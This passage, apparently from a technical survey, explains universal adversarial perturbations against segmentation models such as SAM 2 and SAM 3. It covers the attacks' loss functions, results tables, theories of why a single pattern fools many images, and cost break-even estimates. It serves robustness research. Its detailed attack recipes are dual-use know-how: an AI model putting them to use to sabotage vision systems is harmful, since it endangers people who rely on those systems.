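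- softmax turns those similarities into weights that add up to 1.
- A is the result, the memory-attended features.

Suppose the bank held only two positions, one on a dog and one on grass. For a position in the new frame that looks like the dog, the weights might be 0.9 for the dog and 0.1 for the grass, so the model adds mostly the stored dog features, including the information that they belong to the object.

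According to *3AM* (2026), which builds on SAM 2.1, the memory bank holds the prompted frame, up to six recent frames and up to 16 object pointers, which are short vectors that summarise the object. *A Distractor-Aware Memory for Visual Object Tracking with SAM2* (2024) explains that the first frame always stays in the bank, while the recent frames are removed in the order they arrived. At frame 20, the bank therefore contains frames 1 and 14 to 19. The model drops frame 5 when it reaches frame 12, but an error in frame 5 can last longer because the model used that frame to make the masks it stored for frames 6 to 11.

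### SAM 3's presence score

For a phrase such as "yellow school bus", SAM 3's detector proposes many candidate objects and gives each one a final score:

final score of candidate i = σ(ℓᵢ) · σ(p)

- ℓᵢ is the raw score for how well candidate i matches the phrase.
- p is the raw presence score, a single number for the whole image and phrase.
- σ converts a raw score into a probability between 0 and 1.

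The model keeps candidates with a final score above 0.5. If a bus has a match probability of 0.9 and the presence probability is 0.95, its final score is 0.86 and the model keeps it. If the presence probability drops to 0.5, the final score is 0.45 and the model discards the bus. No final score can be higher than the presence probability, so pushing the presence probability below 0.5 removes every mask.

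Carion and colleagues separated the two scores because deciding whether a bus is in the picture requires information from the whole scene, whereas locating it is a local task. In their tests, the presence score raised SAM 3's main accuracy measure by 1.5 points.

In a video, SAM 3 runs this detector on every frame, and a tracker with a SAM 2-style memory follows the objects already found. From time to time, the model replaces the tracker's masks with confident new detections. When a user selects a single object with a click or a mask, SAM 3 works much like SAM 2 and relies on the tracker.

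### UAP-SAM2: breaking consistency between frames

Zhou and colleagues designed UAP-SAM2 after testing why older attacks fail on SAM 2. In one test, they used DarkSAM to compute a perturbation on a video's first frame and added it to the later frames. Even at a budget of 32/255, more than three times the usual one, SAM 2 still segmented the object fairly well.

Their attack combines three aims:

- Confusion: make the model's output for the object's pixels look like background.
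- Feature shift: move the encoder's features for each frame away from those of the clean frame and towards those of frames from other videos.
- Memory misalignment: reduce the similarity between the features of neighbouring perturbed frames.

To avoid depending on one prompt, they divide each training frame into 256 regions and place a random prompt in each.

Memory misalignment is the part of the attack designed for video. Adding the same pattern to two identical frames gives identical features, so the pattern can only amplify the small differences that movement creates. Zhou and colleagues report that these differences build up, making the current frame's features less and less similar to those of neighbouring frames and the first frame. They call this an avalanche effect.

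The table shows the mIoU of SAM2-T, a small version of SAM 2, at a budget of 10/255. The attacker made all the patterns with clicks, and the tests also used clicks.

| Video dataset | DarkSAM | Best earlier attack | UAP-SAM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube-VOS | 67.5% | 42.6% | 37.0% |
| DAVIS | 57.0% | 52.3% | 42.5% |
| MOSE | 52.0% | 50.8% | 33.7% |

Without an attack, SAM 2 averages over 76% across the study's video and image tests, so UAP-SAM2 removes about half of its accuracy. This is a clear improvement on earlier attacks, but it leaves SAM 2 far above the near-zero scores that DarkSAM caused on the original SAM. Patterns made with boxes were weaker, leaving SAM 2 at 45% to 49% when the tests used clicks. The video tests used 100 videos per dataset with 15 frames each.

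Memory can't fully explain why SAM 2 is harder to attack. Zhou and colleagues also ran the attacks on single frames, where there are no earlier frames for the model to use, and DarkSAM still left an mIoU of 53% to 64%. They suggest that SAM 2's newer architecture and more varied training data also make it more robust.

### UCD: scores, masks and features together

Wang and colleagues' Universal Concept Disruption (UCD) attack targets SAM 3's response to phrase prompts on still images. They measure its effect with two scores.

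Average precision (AP) is precision averaged across all levels of recall, with the candidate masks ranked from highest to lowest score. A mask counts as correct if its IoU with a reference mask exceeds a threshold. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of masks so far that are correct, and recall is the share of reference objects found so far. Wang and colleagues use the COCO benchmark's version of AP, which also averages over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

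Carion and colleagues consider AP a poor guide to practical use because it doesn't check whether the model's confidence is reliable. They introduced classification-gated F1 (cgF1), which uses only predictions with a confidence above 0.5:

cgF1 = 100 · pmF1 · IL_MCC

- pmF1 measures how well the masks match the reference masks, for phrases whose object is in the image.
- IL_MCC measures how well the model decides whether the object is there at all. It is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for answers no better than chance, and −1 if every answer is wrong.

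A pmF1 of 0.65 and an IL_MCC of 0.8 give a cgF1 of 52. If an attack reduced the yes-or-no decision to chance, cgF1 would fall to 0 even if the remaining masks were good.

UCD looks for the pattern that minimises this sum over images and phrases:

0.5 · score + 0.15 · area + 0.5 · overlap − feature change

- Score is the average amount by which the ten highest final scores exceed a set margin.
- Area is the share of the image that the three highest-scoring masks cover.
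- Overlap compares those three masks with the best masks for the clean image. It makes surviving masks move away from the objects.
- Feature change is the squared change in the encoder's features, divided by their squared size on the clean image. The minus sign makes the attack increase it.

Wang and colleagues train only on phrases for things that are in the image. If the prompt is "giraffe" and the street scene has no giraffe, an empty output is correct, so suppressing the score would help the model. UCD is therefore designed to make SAM 3 miss real objects, not to make it find objects that aren't there.

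These are the AP results at a budget of 8/255. GRAT is an older attack on the original SAM and models built on it. Wang and colleagues adapted the attack to SAM 3.

| Dataset | No attack | GRAT | UCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACo-Gold | 65.7% | 24.0% | 18.7% |
| LVIS | 64.0% | 31.8% | 30.5% |
| RefCOCO | 57.3% | 19.1% | 13.8% |
| PhraseCut | 34.3% | 10.0% | 9.4% |
| OpenImages | 75.9% | 23.9% | 21.2% |
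| Average | 59.4% | 21.8% | 18.7% |

Average cgF1 fell from 50.3 to 20.5 on the two datasets that include phrases for absent objects. The same pattern works on SAM 3.1, a related model. Each test used only 100 images per dataset. Wang and colleagues averaged the results over three samples but don't report how much the samples differed, so UCD's three-point lead over GRAT is less certain than the overall drop of about 41 points. The small lead also suggests that most of the damage doesn't require an objective designed for SAM 3.

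The pattern's effect depends heavily on the perturbation budget. At 4/255 it has little effect, lowering average AP only to 56.7%, while at 16/255 it lowers AP to 5.8%. SAM's results with universal patterns also changed sharply between small and medium budgets, but at 4/255 UCD is weaker than the pattern Croce and Hein made for the original SAM.

### Is presence the weak point?

The presence score looks like the obvious target, but attacking it alone hardly works. Wang and colleagues tried three versions of the score term:

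| What the score term lowers | Average AP | Average cgF1 |
|---|---|---|
| Presence only | 57.3% | 45.0 |
| Candidates' match scores only | 37.5% | 32.3 |
| The product of the two | 18.7% | 20.5 |

The presence-only pattern evidently failed to push the presence probability below 0.5 on most new images, since that would have removed every mask. Wang and colleagues don't explain why. They also don't say whether these versions kept the other three terms of the loss, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

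Zhou and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of presence as a target. They ran three older attacks on SAM 3 and found that the ones that lowered the detector's confidence most also damaged the masks most. But this correlation doesn't show that low confidence causes the damage. The detector and the mask decoder depend on the same encoder, so a pattern that scrambles its features would both lower confidence and damage the masks. UCD's results fit this explanation better, since the feature term was the most important part of its loss.

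Similarly, UCD patterns do more damage when trained with phrases that match the images, but much of the damage doesn't depend on matching phrases. Patterns trained with four phrases per image lowered average AP to 18.7%, compared with 46.0% for one phrase. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the phrases so that they no longer matched their images, four phrases still lowered AP to 27.7%, further than two correct phrases did (37.2%). Patterns trained with a grid of 64 clicks and no phrases lowered it to 26.4% when tested on phrases.

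### AdvPCS: training on the hardest prompts

The attack in Zhou and colleagues' 2026 study, AdvPCS, covers clicks, boxes and phrases. They choose the most resistant prompts for training as follows:

1. For phrases, a language model writes several versions with similar meanings.
2. For clicks, the candidates are points towards the left, the centre and the right of the object.
3. For boxes, the candidates are a tight box and versions enlarged by 15% and 30%.
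4. From each group, the attacker picks the prompt that makes the detector most confident that the object is there.
5. The attacker then updates the pattern against the three chosen prompts together.

This is a min-max problem. The method picks the prompt that makes the attack hardest, then optimizes the pattern to make the model as inaccurate as possible. The search covers only a few candidate prompts, so an untested one could be harder to attack.

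The loss pushes the presence score and the scores of individual candidates towards a raw value of −4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 1%. The candidate scores for boxes count five times as much as those for clicks and phrases because boxes proved harder to attack. Another term penalises differences between the three kinds of prompt so that the pattern doesn't specialise in one.

For video, AdvPCS compares how the memory changes between neighbouring frames with and without the pattern. Suppose an object pointer had only two numbers and moved from (0, 0) to (1, 0) in the clean video. The attack does best if the pointer moves in the opposite direction in the perturbed video, for example to (−1, 0). UAP-SAM2 only pushes neighbouring perturbed frames apart, whereas AdvPCS also uses the clean video to determine which direction the memory should not move in.

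Zhou and colleagues trained the patterns on SA-Co, the dataset released with SAM 3, using a budget of 10/255. The table shows SAM 3's mIoU.

| Prompt and dataset | Video, no attack | Video, AdvPCS | Images, no attack | Images, AdvPCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase, SA-Co | 68.5% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 0.1% |
| Click, YouTube-VOS | 85.3% | 6.3% | 74.2% | 0.1% |
| Click, MOSE | 69.1% | 8.2% | 78.9% | 0.8% |
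| Click, DAVIS | 69.7% | 7.9% | 68.2% | 0.3% |
| Box, YouTube-VOS | 88.3% | 39.6% | 88.2% | 4.2% |
| Box, MOSE | 75.2% | 25.2% | 86.5% | 8.0% |
| Box, DAVIS | 88.1% | 41.1% | 88.0% | 4.0% |
| Average | 77.7% | 18.3% | 81.7% | 2.5% |

Results vary widely around the video average of 18.3%. Under attack, the average mIoU is 7.5% with clicks and 35.3% with boxes, so SAM 3 keeps about two fifths of its accuracy when prompted with a box. The score of zero for phrases comes from the easiest test for the attack, because the pattern was trained on data from SA-Co but not on the other datasets.

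Box prompts withstand the attack much better in video than in still images. Memory may help the model keep track of an object once a box has located it, but Zhou and colleagues don't test this. They also trained separate perturbations for video and images.

Users can also recover part of the mask by adding clicks. With five clicks instead of one, the average mIoU under attack in video rises from 7.5% to 19.7%. Most of that gain comes with the second click.

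The image tests used 15 frames from each of 100 randomly chosen videos per dataset. Frames from one video look alike, so the 1,500 frames per dataset contain far fewer independent scenes.

### AUV: corrupting the first memory

In *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, Shen, Liu and Ding argue that earlier attacks target the wrong output. An attack may remove the visible mask but leave the object in memory, because the memory encoder receives the mask's raw values before the model turns them into a yes or no for each pixel.

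Suppose the raw values are −1 inside a dog's outline and −8 outside it. Both are below zero, so the visible mask is empty. But the raw values still contain the dog's outline, and the memory encoder can store it, so the model may find the dog again in a later frame.

Their attack, AUV, therefore has one objective for the first frame and another for the frames that follow. The first-frame loss is:

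L = d(attacked, empty) + exp( −10 · d(attacked, clean) )

- d is the average squared difference between two memory entries.
- "Attacked" is the entry for the perturbed first frame.
- "Empty" is the entry for the clean frame with a blank mask, as if there were no object.
- "Clean" is the normal entry for the clean frame and its mask.

Minimising L makes the stored entry look as if the user had selected nothing. The second term is 1 when the attacked and clean entries are identical, 0.37 when they differ by 0.1, and 0.007 when they differ by 0.5, so it hardly affects the pattern once the entries are far apart.

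For later frames, AUV flattens the memory-attended features A, the mixture that the mask decoder receives, by minimising their variance. Normally these features stand out where the object is. If four positions have the values 1, 1, 1 and 9, the last one is easy to pick out, and the variance is 12. If all four have the value 3, the variance is 0 and the decoder can't tell where the object is. The flat features lead to a bad mask, which the memory encoder stores, so the damage spreads to the frames that follow.

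Shen and colleagues first optimise the pattern on initial frames alone, then on whole clips with both losses. They argue that otherwise the attack on later frames has to overcome a strong, correct memory of the initial frame.

The results are J&F scores, a standard measure for video segmentation. J is the IoU of the predicted and reference masks, F measures how closely their outlines match, and the J&F score is the average of the two, on a scale from 0 to 100. The YouTube-VOS row in the table uses a closely related average that gives equal weight to object types that were and weren't in the training data. All patterns in the table have a budget of 10/255, and Shen and colleagues trained both attacks on SAM 3 with the same settings.

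| Dataset and prompt | No attack | UAP-SAM2 | AUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVIS17, mask | 92.2 | 55.4 | 8.4 |
| DAVIS17, click | 72.1 | 23.9 | 7.1 |
| DAVIS17, box | 89.1 | 47.4 | 7.6 |
| YouTube-VOS 2019, mask | 89.7 | 46.3 | 14.0 |
| MOSEv1, mask | 78.4 | 36.4 | 21.1 |
| MOSEv2, mask | 60.3 | 30.4 | 24.6 |

AUV's advantage is greatest for mask and box prompts, where earlier attacks were least effective. It also takes effect sooner. On DAVIS17 with mask prompts, the score first falls by at least half 5.5% of the way through the video on average, compared with 52.5% for UAP-SAM2. Scores fall that far in 89% of frames with AUV and 36% with UAP-SAM2.

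With phrase prompts, AUV had less room to improve on UAP-SAM2, which had already reduced cgF1 from 29.3 to 1.7 on one set of videos. AUV reduced it to 0.1, although its training used no phrases.

DAVIS17 has only 30 validation videos, but YouTube-VOS 2019 has 507 and the two MOSE datasets have over 300 each, so the main finding doesn't rest on a small sample. The MOSEv2 scores are harder to interpret, because a weaker pattern, at 4/255, gave a lower score (21.0) than the one at 10/255 (24.6). Objects in the MOSE videos often disappear for a while, and the correct mask is then empty, which may keep the score up even when the attack succeeds.

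On DAVIS17 with masks, the score was 12.3 at 8/255, 18.1 at 6/255 and 55.6 at 4/255. As with UCD, the attack loses most of its effect when the budget drops from medium to small. AUV still does considerable damage at 4/255, but it was trained on far more material.

### Why memory is a shared weak point

To test what each half of AUV contributes, Shen and colleagues trained patterns on the first frame only, on later frames only, and on both. They then added each pattern to different parts of the DAVIS17 videos. The table shows J&F scores with mask prompts. Without an attack, the score is 92.2.

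| Pattern trained on | Added to first frame only | Added to later frames only | Added to all frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| First frame | 47.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Later frames | 70.1 | 13.6 | 28.9 |
| Both | 23.3 | 9.6 | 8.4 |

When the pattern is on every frame, either half of the attack alone lowers the score to between 26 and 29, and both together lower it to 8.4. The first memory entry and the later features therefore give the model two partly separate ways to track the object, and a strong attack has to disrupt both.

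Unexpectedly, the patterns trained on only one part of the video work better when the first frame is clean than when every frame has the pattern. A pattern on every frame may change the stored and current features in similar ways, so the model can still match them. If only the later frames have the pattern, their features may no longer match those of the clean first frame. Training on both parts removes the model's advantage when every frame has the pattern.

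Memory also explains much of AUV's success with different prompts. Shen and colleagues gave SAM 3 the same object with a mask, a click and a box, and compared the resulting features using cosine similarity. These are the averages for DAVIS17:

| Prompts compared | Features in the mask decoder | First memory entry |
|---|---|---|
| Mask and click | 0.780 | 0.983 |
| Mask and box | 0.682 | 0.997 |
| Click and box | 0.860 | 0.985 |

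The decoder's features vary with the prompt, so an attack on the decoder's output can become tied to the prompts used in training. Most of that variation is gone once the object is stored in memory, so attacking the memory entry produced by a mask prompt is similar to attacking one produced by a click or a box.

The attack results are consistent with this. A pattern trained with masks lowered the score to 7.1 for clicks and 7.6 for boxes. Patterns trained with clicks and boxes transferred less well to masks, lowering the score to 17.7 and 15.2 respectively, but both did far more damage than UAP-SAM2.

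The similarity figures probably overstate how much the entries agree about the object. Each memory entry combines the mask with features of the frame, which is the same for all three prompts, so two entries could be very similar even if their masks differed. Comparing the normal entry with the one for a blank mask would show how much of the similarity comes from the frame, but Shen and colleagues don't report that comparison.

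AUV also works on still images, which involve no memory of earlier frames. On ADE20K with box prompts, it reduced SAM 3's mIoU from 81.4% to 15.8%, while UAP-SAM2 reduced it to 61.9%. The pattern must therefore damage the encoder's features as well as the memory built from them. The encoder is a weak point shared by all prompts in both images and video, along with memory in the case of video.

The same approach works on other models with a memory, although the attacker has to compute a new pattern for each. With mask prompts on DAVIS17, it reduced the J&F score of a larger SAM 2.1 model from 89.0 to 12.1. It also reduced the scores of two models outside the Segment Anything series, Cutie from 87.9 to 18.3 and XMem from 86.2 to 24.0.

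### From perturbed frames to clean ones

A real attacker might not control every frame of a video. In the ablation table, AUV reduced the score to only 9.6 even when the first frame was clean, so a correct memory of the prompted frame doesn't protect the model if all the later frames have the pattern. Starting even later makes little difference. When Shen and colleagues introduced the pattern at frame 20, the score fell by at least half in 88% of the remaining frames. By contrast, the earlier finding for SAM 2 was that perturbing a single frame in the middle of a video did little.

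Wang and colleagues tested the opposite case, where an attacker perturbs only the beginning of a clip. They used UCD on 15-frame clips, with 50 videos and 200 combinations of video and phrase. They perturbed the first 1, 7 or 14 frames and measured AP only on the clean frames that followed.

| Perturbed frames | Clean frames tested | AP, no attack | AP after the attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
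| 1 | 14 | 47.5% | 43.5% | 4.0 points |
| 7 | 8 | 48.3% | 43.0% | 5.3 points |
| 14 | 1 | 53.9% | 43.6% | 10.4 points |

The damage carries over to clean frames, even though Wang and colleagues made the pattern entirely from still images. But the effect is modest. After 14 perturbed frames in a row, SAM 3 keeps about four fifths of its normal AP on the next clean frame. The last row is the least certain because it uses only one frame from each clip.

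AUV carries over much more strongly. With the pattern on the first frame alone, the J&F score on DAVIS17 fell from 92.2 to 23.3. The two tests use different measures, and only AUV trains its pattern to corrupt memory. The prompts probably matter too. In Wang and colleagues' test, SAM 3 can search each clean frame for the phrase again and replace a lost track with a new detection. In Shen and colleagues' test, the user supplies a mask once, and the model has to rely on what it stored. Neither study tests the same pattern with both kinds of prompt, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the attack rather than the model's chance to detect the object again.

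## Why can one pattern mislead a model on many images?

A universal pattern must exploit a weakness that most images share, while an image-specific perturbation can exploit whatever makes one image easy to misread. In a survey, Zhang and colleagues divide explanations of the shared weakness into geometric ones, about the borders between classes, and feature-based ones, about what the network detects in the pattern itself. They describe research on the question as still in its infancy. Other proposals concern the pattern's low contrast and fine detail. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, so many of the conclusions about segmentation are inferences.

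### Directions that many images share

The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label points straight at the nearest decision boundary, so it shows which way the boundary faces near that image. If boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, a universal pattern would have to be about as large as the random noise needed to fool the classifier. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put that noise at about 20,000 for most ImageNet photographs, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Their universal pattern measured 2,000, which suggests that boundaries near different images face in related directions.

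They used CaffeNet to test how far the directions agree:

1. Compute the smallest perturbation for each of many images and scale them all to length 1.
2. Collect them in a matrix and compute its singular values, which show how strongly the perturbations line up along each of a series of perpendicular directions.
3. Keep the 100 strongest directions, mix them at random and add the mixture to new images.

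The singular values of the perturbations fell quickly, unlike those of random directions, so most of the perturbations lie close to a small subspace of all possible directions. A random mixture from that subspace fooled the model on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for random noise and 85% for the optimised pattern.

If the boundaries between classes are flat, shared directions only partly explain why one pattern can mislead a model on many images. With two equally common classes and a single flat boundary, a fixed pattern that pushes one class across the boundary pushes the other away from it, so it can fool the model on only half of the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) therefore studied the curvature of the boundaries in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*.

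The paper proves that small universal perturbations exist if the boundaries near most images curve around them along the same directions. For example, suppose an image lies one unit below a boundary. If the boundary is flat, moving the image sideways never takes it across. If the boundary is instead a circle of radius 2 that surrounds the image, with its top still one unit above, a sideways step of about 1.73 in either direction reaches it.

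The test used LeNet, a small classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. From 100 training images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the directions with the greatest average curvature. Random mixtures of these directions fooled nearly 85% of new images and were a fifth of the size that random noise would need to be. The original algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Mixtures based on the flat model did worse. The most curved directions also partly overlapped across networks, which could explain why universal patterns transfer.

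Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for shared directions inside the network instead of at its decision boundaries. For a small pattern δ, the change in a layer's activations is approximately:

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ J(x) · δ

Here f(x) is the layer's output for image x, and its Jacobian J(x) measures how much each activation changes when each pixel value changes slightly. The attacker looks for a single perturbation δ that makes J(x) · δ as large as possible over a batch of images. This δ is a generalised singular vector of the batch's stacked Jacobians.

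The best patterns made from 64 images with a perturbation budget of 10/255 fooled VGG-19 on 60% of new images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet50 on 44%. With only 16 images, the figure for VGG-19 was still 56%, so the network must respond to small changes in much the same way across many images.

A bigger change in the activations doesn't always fool more images. One later layer of VGG-19 had a singular value almost four times that of the best layer, but its pattern fooled only 52% of images. Layers near the input generally gave better patterns, and many of these looked like collections of edges. The method doesn't use labels, so an attacker could apply it directly to a segmentation encoder, such as the VGG16 in FCN-8s.

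### The pattern as the stronger signal

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, propose that the network responds to the pattern as the signal and to the image as noise, whereas people see an image with some noise on it.

Their test uses logits, the raw scores that a classifier gives to every class before it converts them into probabilities. They run the network three times, on the image alone, on the pattern alone and on the two added together. They then calculate the Pearson correlation between the lists of logits:

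correlation(X, Y) = covariance(X, Y) / ( σ(X) · σ(Y) )

σ is the standard deviation. The result is 1 if two lists rise and fall together perfectly, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Here is an invented example with three classes:

| Input | Dog | Car | Sea lion | Correlation with the sum's logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 8 | 2 | 1 | −0.61 |
| Pattern alone | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.99 |
| Image plus pattern | 2 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

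In this example the pattern dominates. To check the measure, Zhang and colleagues added together 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and the correlation correctly identified that photograph in 96% of those cases.

They then tried several kinds of perturbation on VGG-19. When they added a universal pattern aimed at the class "sea lion" to an image, the resulting logits followed those of the pattern alone and had almost no correlation with those of the image alone. An untargeted universal pattern also dominated the image, but less strongly. With image-specific perturbations, the image still determined most of the logits, even though the label was wrong. The dominance explanation therefore applies to universal patterns, and it fits targeted ones best.

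If images act only as noise added to the pattern, the attacker's choice of images for making it should matter little, and this was largely true. Targeted patterns made for GoogLeNet with ImageNet photographs caused the model to assign 59.9% of test images to the chosen class, and patterns made with three unrelated photograph collections did so for 58.9% to 60.0%. But plain white images and random noise gave worse results, so the attacker needs images that resemble real photographs.

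*SAM Meets UAP* builds its contrastive loss on this idea and provides some evidence for it from a segmentation model. SAM's encoder responds to a photograph with the pattern added much as it responds to the pattern alone. The paper concludes that the pattern works through its own features rather than through weak spots in each image.

This is weak evidence because the loss trained the pattern to produce that response. It shows that a pattern can dominate SAM's encoder within a budget of 10/255, but not that every successful attack on SAM works this way.

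### A faint picture of another street

Metzen and colleagues found that a pattern that forces the segmentation of one target street scene onto every image has local structure resembling that scene. It has mostly horizontal and vertical edges where the target has buildings and fences. When they gave FCN-8s the pattern alone, without a photograph, the network's output strongly resembled the target segmentation. They show this in a figure, for a pattern with a perturbation limit of 20/255, but report no score for the resemblance.

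This is direct evidence from a segmentation network that a universal pattern can contain its own features. It doesn't explain why such faint features override a photograph's own edges, which may be ten times as strong. Metzen and colleagues suggest the cause may be the network's robustness to changes in contrast. A useful network has to recognise a fence in fog as well as in sunlight, so it may respond more to the arrangement of edges than to their strength.

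They didn't test this suggestion, and it seems incomplete. Robustness to contrast could make a model respond to a faint fence as strongly as to a high-contrast one, but that would only give the pattern as much influence as the photograph.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) supports the same conclusion with an experiment on hiding pictures. The researchers divided a picture's pixel values by ten and trained a network to restore it. The network could restore the faint picture when given it alone, but not after they had added it to an ordinary photograph. This network was neither a classifier nor a segmentation model, so the comparison is loose. Still, the result suggests that a pattern must differ from the photograph in some way to mislead a model, and that being a faint copy of a scene isn't enough.

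### Which frequencies matter

One possible difference is frequency. Photographs consist mostly of low and medium frequencies, while fine texture and sharp edges have high ones. Zhang and colleagues took different frequency bands from images, scaled them to the same strength and added them to other photographs. The higher the band, the more it dominated the classifier's output, and frequency influenced the output more than strength did.

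Zhang and colleagues also made universal patterns without low frequencies. These fooled five ImageNet classifiers on 78% to 92% of images, 0.3 to 8 percentage points less than unrestricted patterns did. This shows that an attacker doesn't need low frequencies. Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that universal perturbations are strictly a high-frequency phenomenon, but the result doesn't rule out a low-frequency pattern that works.

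Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, found that middle frequencies were the most harmful. Their universal pattern is a single wave, like stripes across the picture. For several architectures, it changed the labels of about 40% of images at a perturbation size of 10/255 and 70% at 20/255. The attacker only has to choose the wave's frequency, and can do so without the network's weights by watching which labels change.

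Tsuzuku and Sato explain this with the mathematics of convolution. A convolutional layer turns a wave into another wave of the same frequency and changes only its strength. Suppose two layers amplify one frequency by 3 and then 2, and another by 1 and then 4. The first becomes 6 times as strong and the second only 4 times, so the first disturbs the output more, whatever the image. Their proof leaves out the non-linear steps between the layers of real networks, so they rely on experiments for those networks.

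The two papers may disagree less than they appear to. Zhang and colleagues treat all frequencies outside a chosen low-frequency region as high, so their filter may let through some of the middle frequencies that Tsuzuku and Sato found most harmful.

Results on segmentation models don't show whether broad patches or fine texture do more to mislead a model. PB-UAP's loss rewards broad patches and DarkSAM's rewards fine texture, yet both attacks reduce mIoU to low levels. The attacks target different models, and both losses contain other terms that could explain most of the damage. A clearer test would split a finished pattern into frequency bands, scale each band to the same perturbation budget and measure mIoU with each band applied separately.

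### What the explanations predict for segmentation

Metzen and colleagues expected overlapping receptive fields to make universal patterns rarer, but not every explanation leads to that expectation. The predictions in this table are inferences from work that mostly concerns classifiers:

| Explanation | Effect of overlapping receptive fields | Easiest aim | Output for the pattern alone |
|---|---|---|---|
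| Geometry | Makes the attack harder, since one direction must cross the boundaries of many pixels as well as many images | Any wrong output | Not necessarily a coherent scene |
| Dominance | May help, since neighbouring pixels receive the same false evidence | One fixed map | The false segmentation |
| Contrast | May help, for the same reason | One fixed map | The false segmentation, even if the pattern is fainter |
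| Frequency | Little effect, since a repeating pattern disturbs every region | Any wrong output | Depends on how the attacker arranged the frequencies |

The result with the fixed street map supports the dominance explanation, because the network produced something close to the target both from new images with the pattern added and from the pattern alone. Overlap evidently didn't prevent this. The geometric explanation doesn't rule out the result, but it gives no particular reason to expect a coherent street.

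Erasing pedestrians is harder to explain by dominance alone. That pattern left 86% of the background unchanged, far more than two different streets are likely to have in common, so the network must still have relied on the photograph for most of the background. If the photograph had been only noise to the network, its roads and buildings would have disappeared along with the people. The pattern must have overridden the evidence for pedestrians and left much of the rest intact, which fits better with directions that cross the boundary between "pedestrian" and other classes in many images.

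How patterns transfer between networks suggests that both explanations are partly right. A pattern made to get the label "sea lion" from VGG-16 changed ResNet-152's label on 37% of images, but to "sea lion" on only 0.01%. Similarly, the street pattern made on FCN-8s ruined PSPNet's segmentations without producing the intended street. The dominant features seem to be specific to one network, while several networks share some of the harmful directions.

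The geometric and dominance explanations can also apply to the same attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their pattern made GoogLeNet assign most images to a few dominant labels, although their algorithm did not target any particular label. They suspect that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. A pattern that moves many images into one of these regions pushes them across decision boundaries in a shared direction, and it may also contain features of that region's label.

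Convolution can't fully explain why universal patterns work on segmentation models, because they also mislead SAM, whose image encoder is a transformer. Running the random-mixture experiment on such a model would help decide between geometry and dominance. Geometry would be the better explanation if mixtures of shared directions ruined most masks about as well as an optimised pattern, even though the encoder responded only weakly to the mixtures alone. Dominance would be more likely if the only patterns that worked were ones the encoder responded to strongly on their own.

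## What does a universal perturbation cost to make and to use?

An attacker computes a universal perturbation once, then adds it to each new image with almost no further computation. An image-specific attack needs no preparation, but it takes many gradient steps for every image. Which attack needs less computation overall depends on how many images the attacker wants to alter.

### When the universal pattern becomes cheaper

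Papers count their work in different units. One "iteration" in the 2017 attack covers every training image, while one "update" in UCD, the attack on SAM 3's response to phrases, covers a single image. A common unit is the gradient computation, meaning one forward and one backward pass for one image. The two costs are then:

image-specific cost = N · K · c

universal cost = G · c + N · a

- N is the number of images under attack.
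- K is the number of gradient steps that the image-specific attack spends on each image.
- G is the number of gradient computations needed to make the universal pattern.
- c is the cost of one gradient computation.
- a is the cost of adding the pattern to one image and clipping the result.

Since a is tiny compared with c, the universal pattern becomes cheaper once N exceeds about G/K.

Croce and Hein give both numbers for the original SAM. Their universal pattern took 500 steps with 10 images each, so G is 5,000, and their image-specific attack used 100 steps per image. The break-even point is therefore 5,000/100 = 50 images. For 20 images, the image-specific attack would need 2,000 gradient computations, fewer than the universal pattern, but for 1,000 images it would need 100,000, or 20 times as many as the universal pattern.

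The 2017 attack has a much higher break-even point. To force one street map onto every image, Metzen and colleagues ran 60 iterations over 2,975 training images, which took 178,500 gradient computations. Compared with an image-specific attack that also runs 60 steps, the universal pattern breaks even after 2,975 images, or about 99 seconds of video at 30 frames a second. This equals the number of training images because both attacks use 60 gradient computations per image. The validation set had only 500 images, and attacking those one by one would have taken 30,000 gradient computations, about a sixth of what the universal pattern took.

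With a promptable model, an attacker who targets the final mask may have to rerun an image-specific attack for each new prompt. Five prompts per image would then require five times the computation and lower the break-even point to a fifth. Attacking the image embedding instead avoids these reruns.

### Published training budgets

The table gives the same calculation for the attacks whose settings are reported in enough detail. The last three columns show how many images an attacker would have to alter before the universal pattern took less total computation than an image-specific attack with 10, 100 or 300 steps.

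| Pattern | Calculation | Gradient computations | 10 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street map, 2017 | 60 × 2,975 images | 178,500 | 17,850 | 1,785 | 595 |
| Hidden pedestrians, 2017 | 60 × 1,700 images | 102,000 | 10,200 | 1,020 | 340 |
| SAM's embedding | 500 × 10 images | 5,000 | 500 | 50 | 17 |
| UCD on SAM 3 | 2 × 100 images | 200 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| AdvPCS on SAM 3, still images | 15 × 1,500 frames | 22,500 | 2,250 | 225 | 75 |
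| AUV on SAM 3, video | 10 passes over 3,471 videos | 59,000–253,000 | 5,900–25,300 | 590–2,530 | 197–845 |

Each gradient computation takes more compute in the SAM 3 rows than in the 2017 row. SAM 3 is a far larger model, and its 1,008 by 1,008 images have about twice as many pixels as the 1,024 by 512 images that the 2017 network processed.

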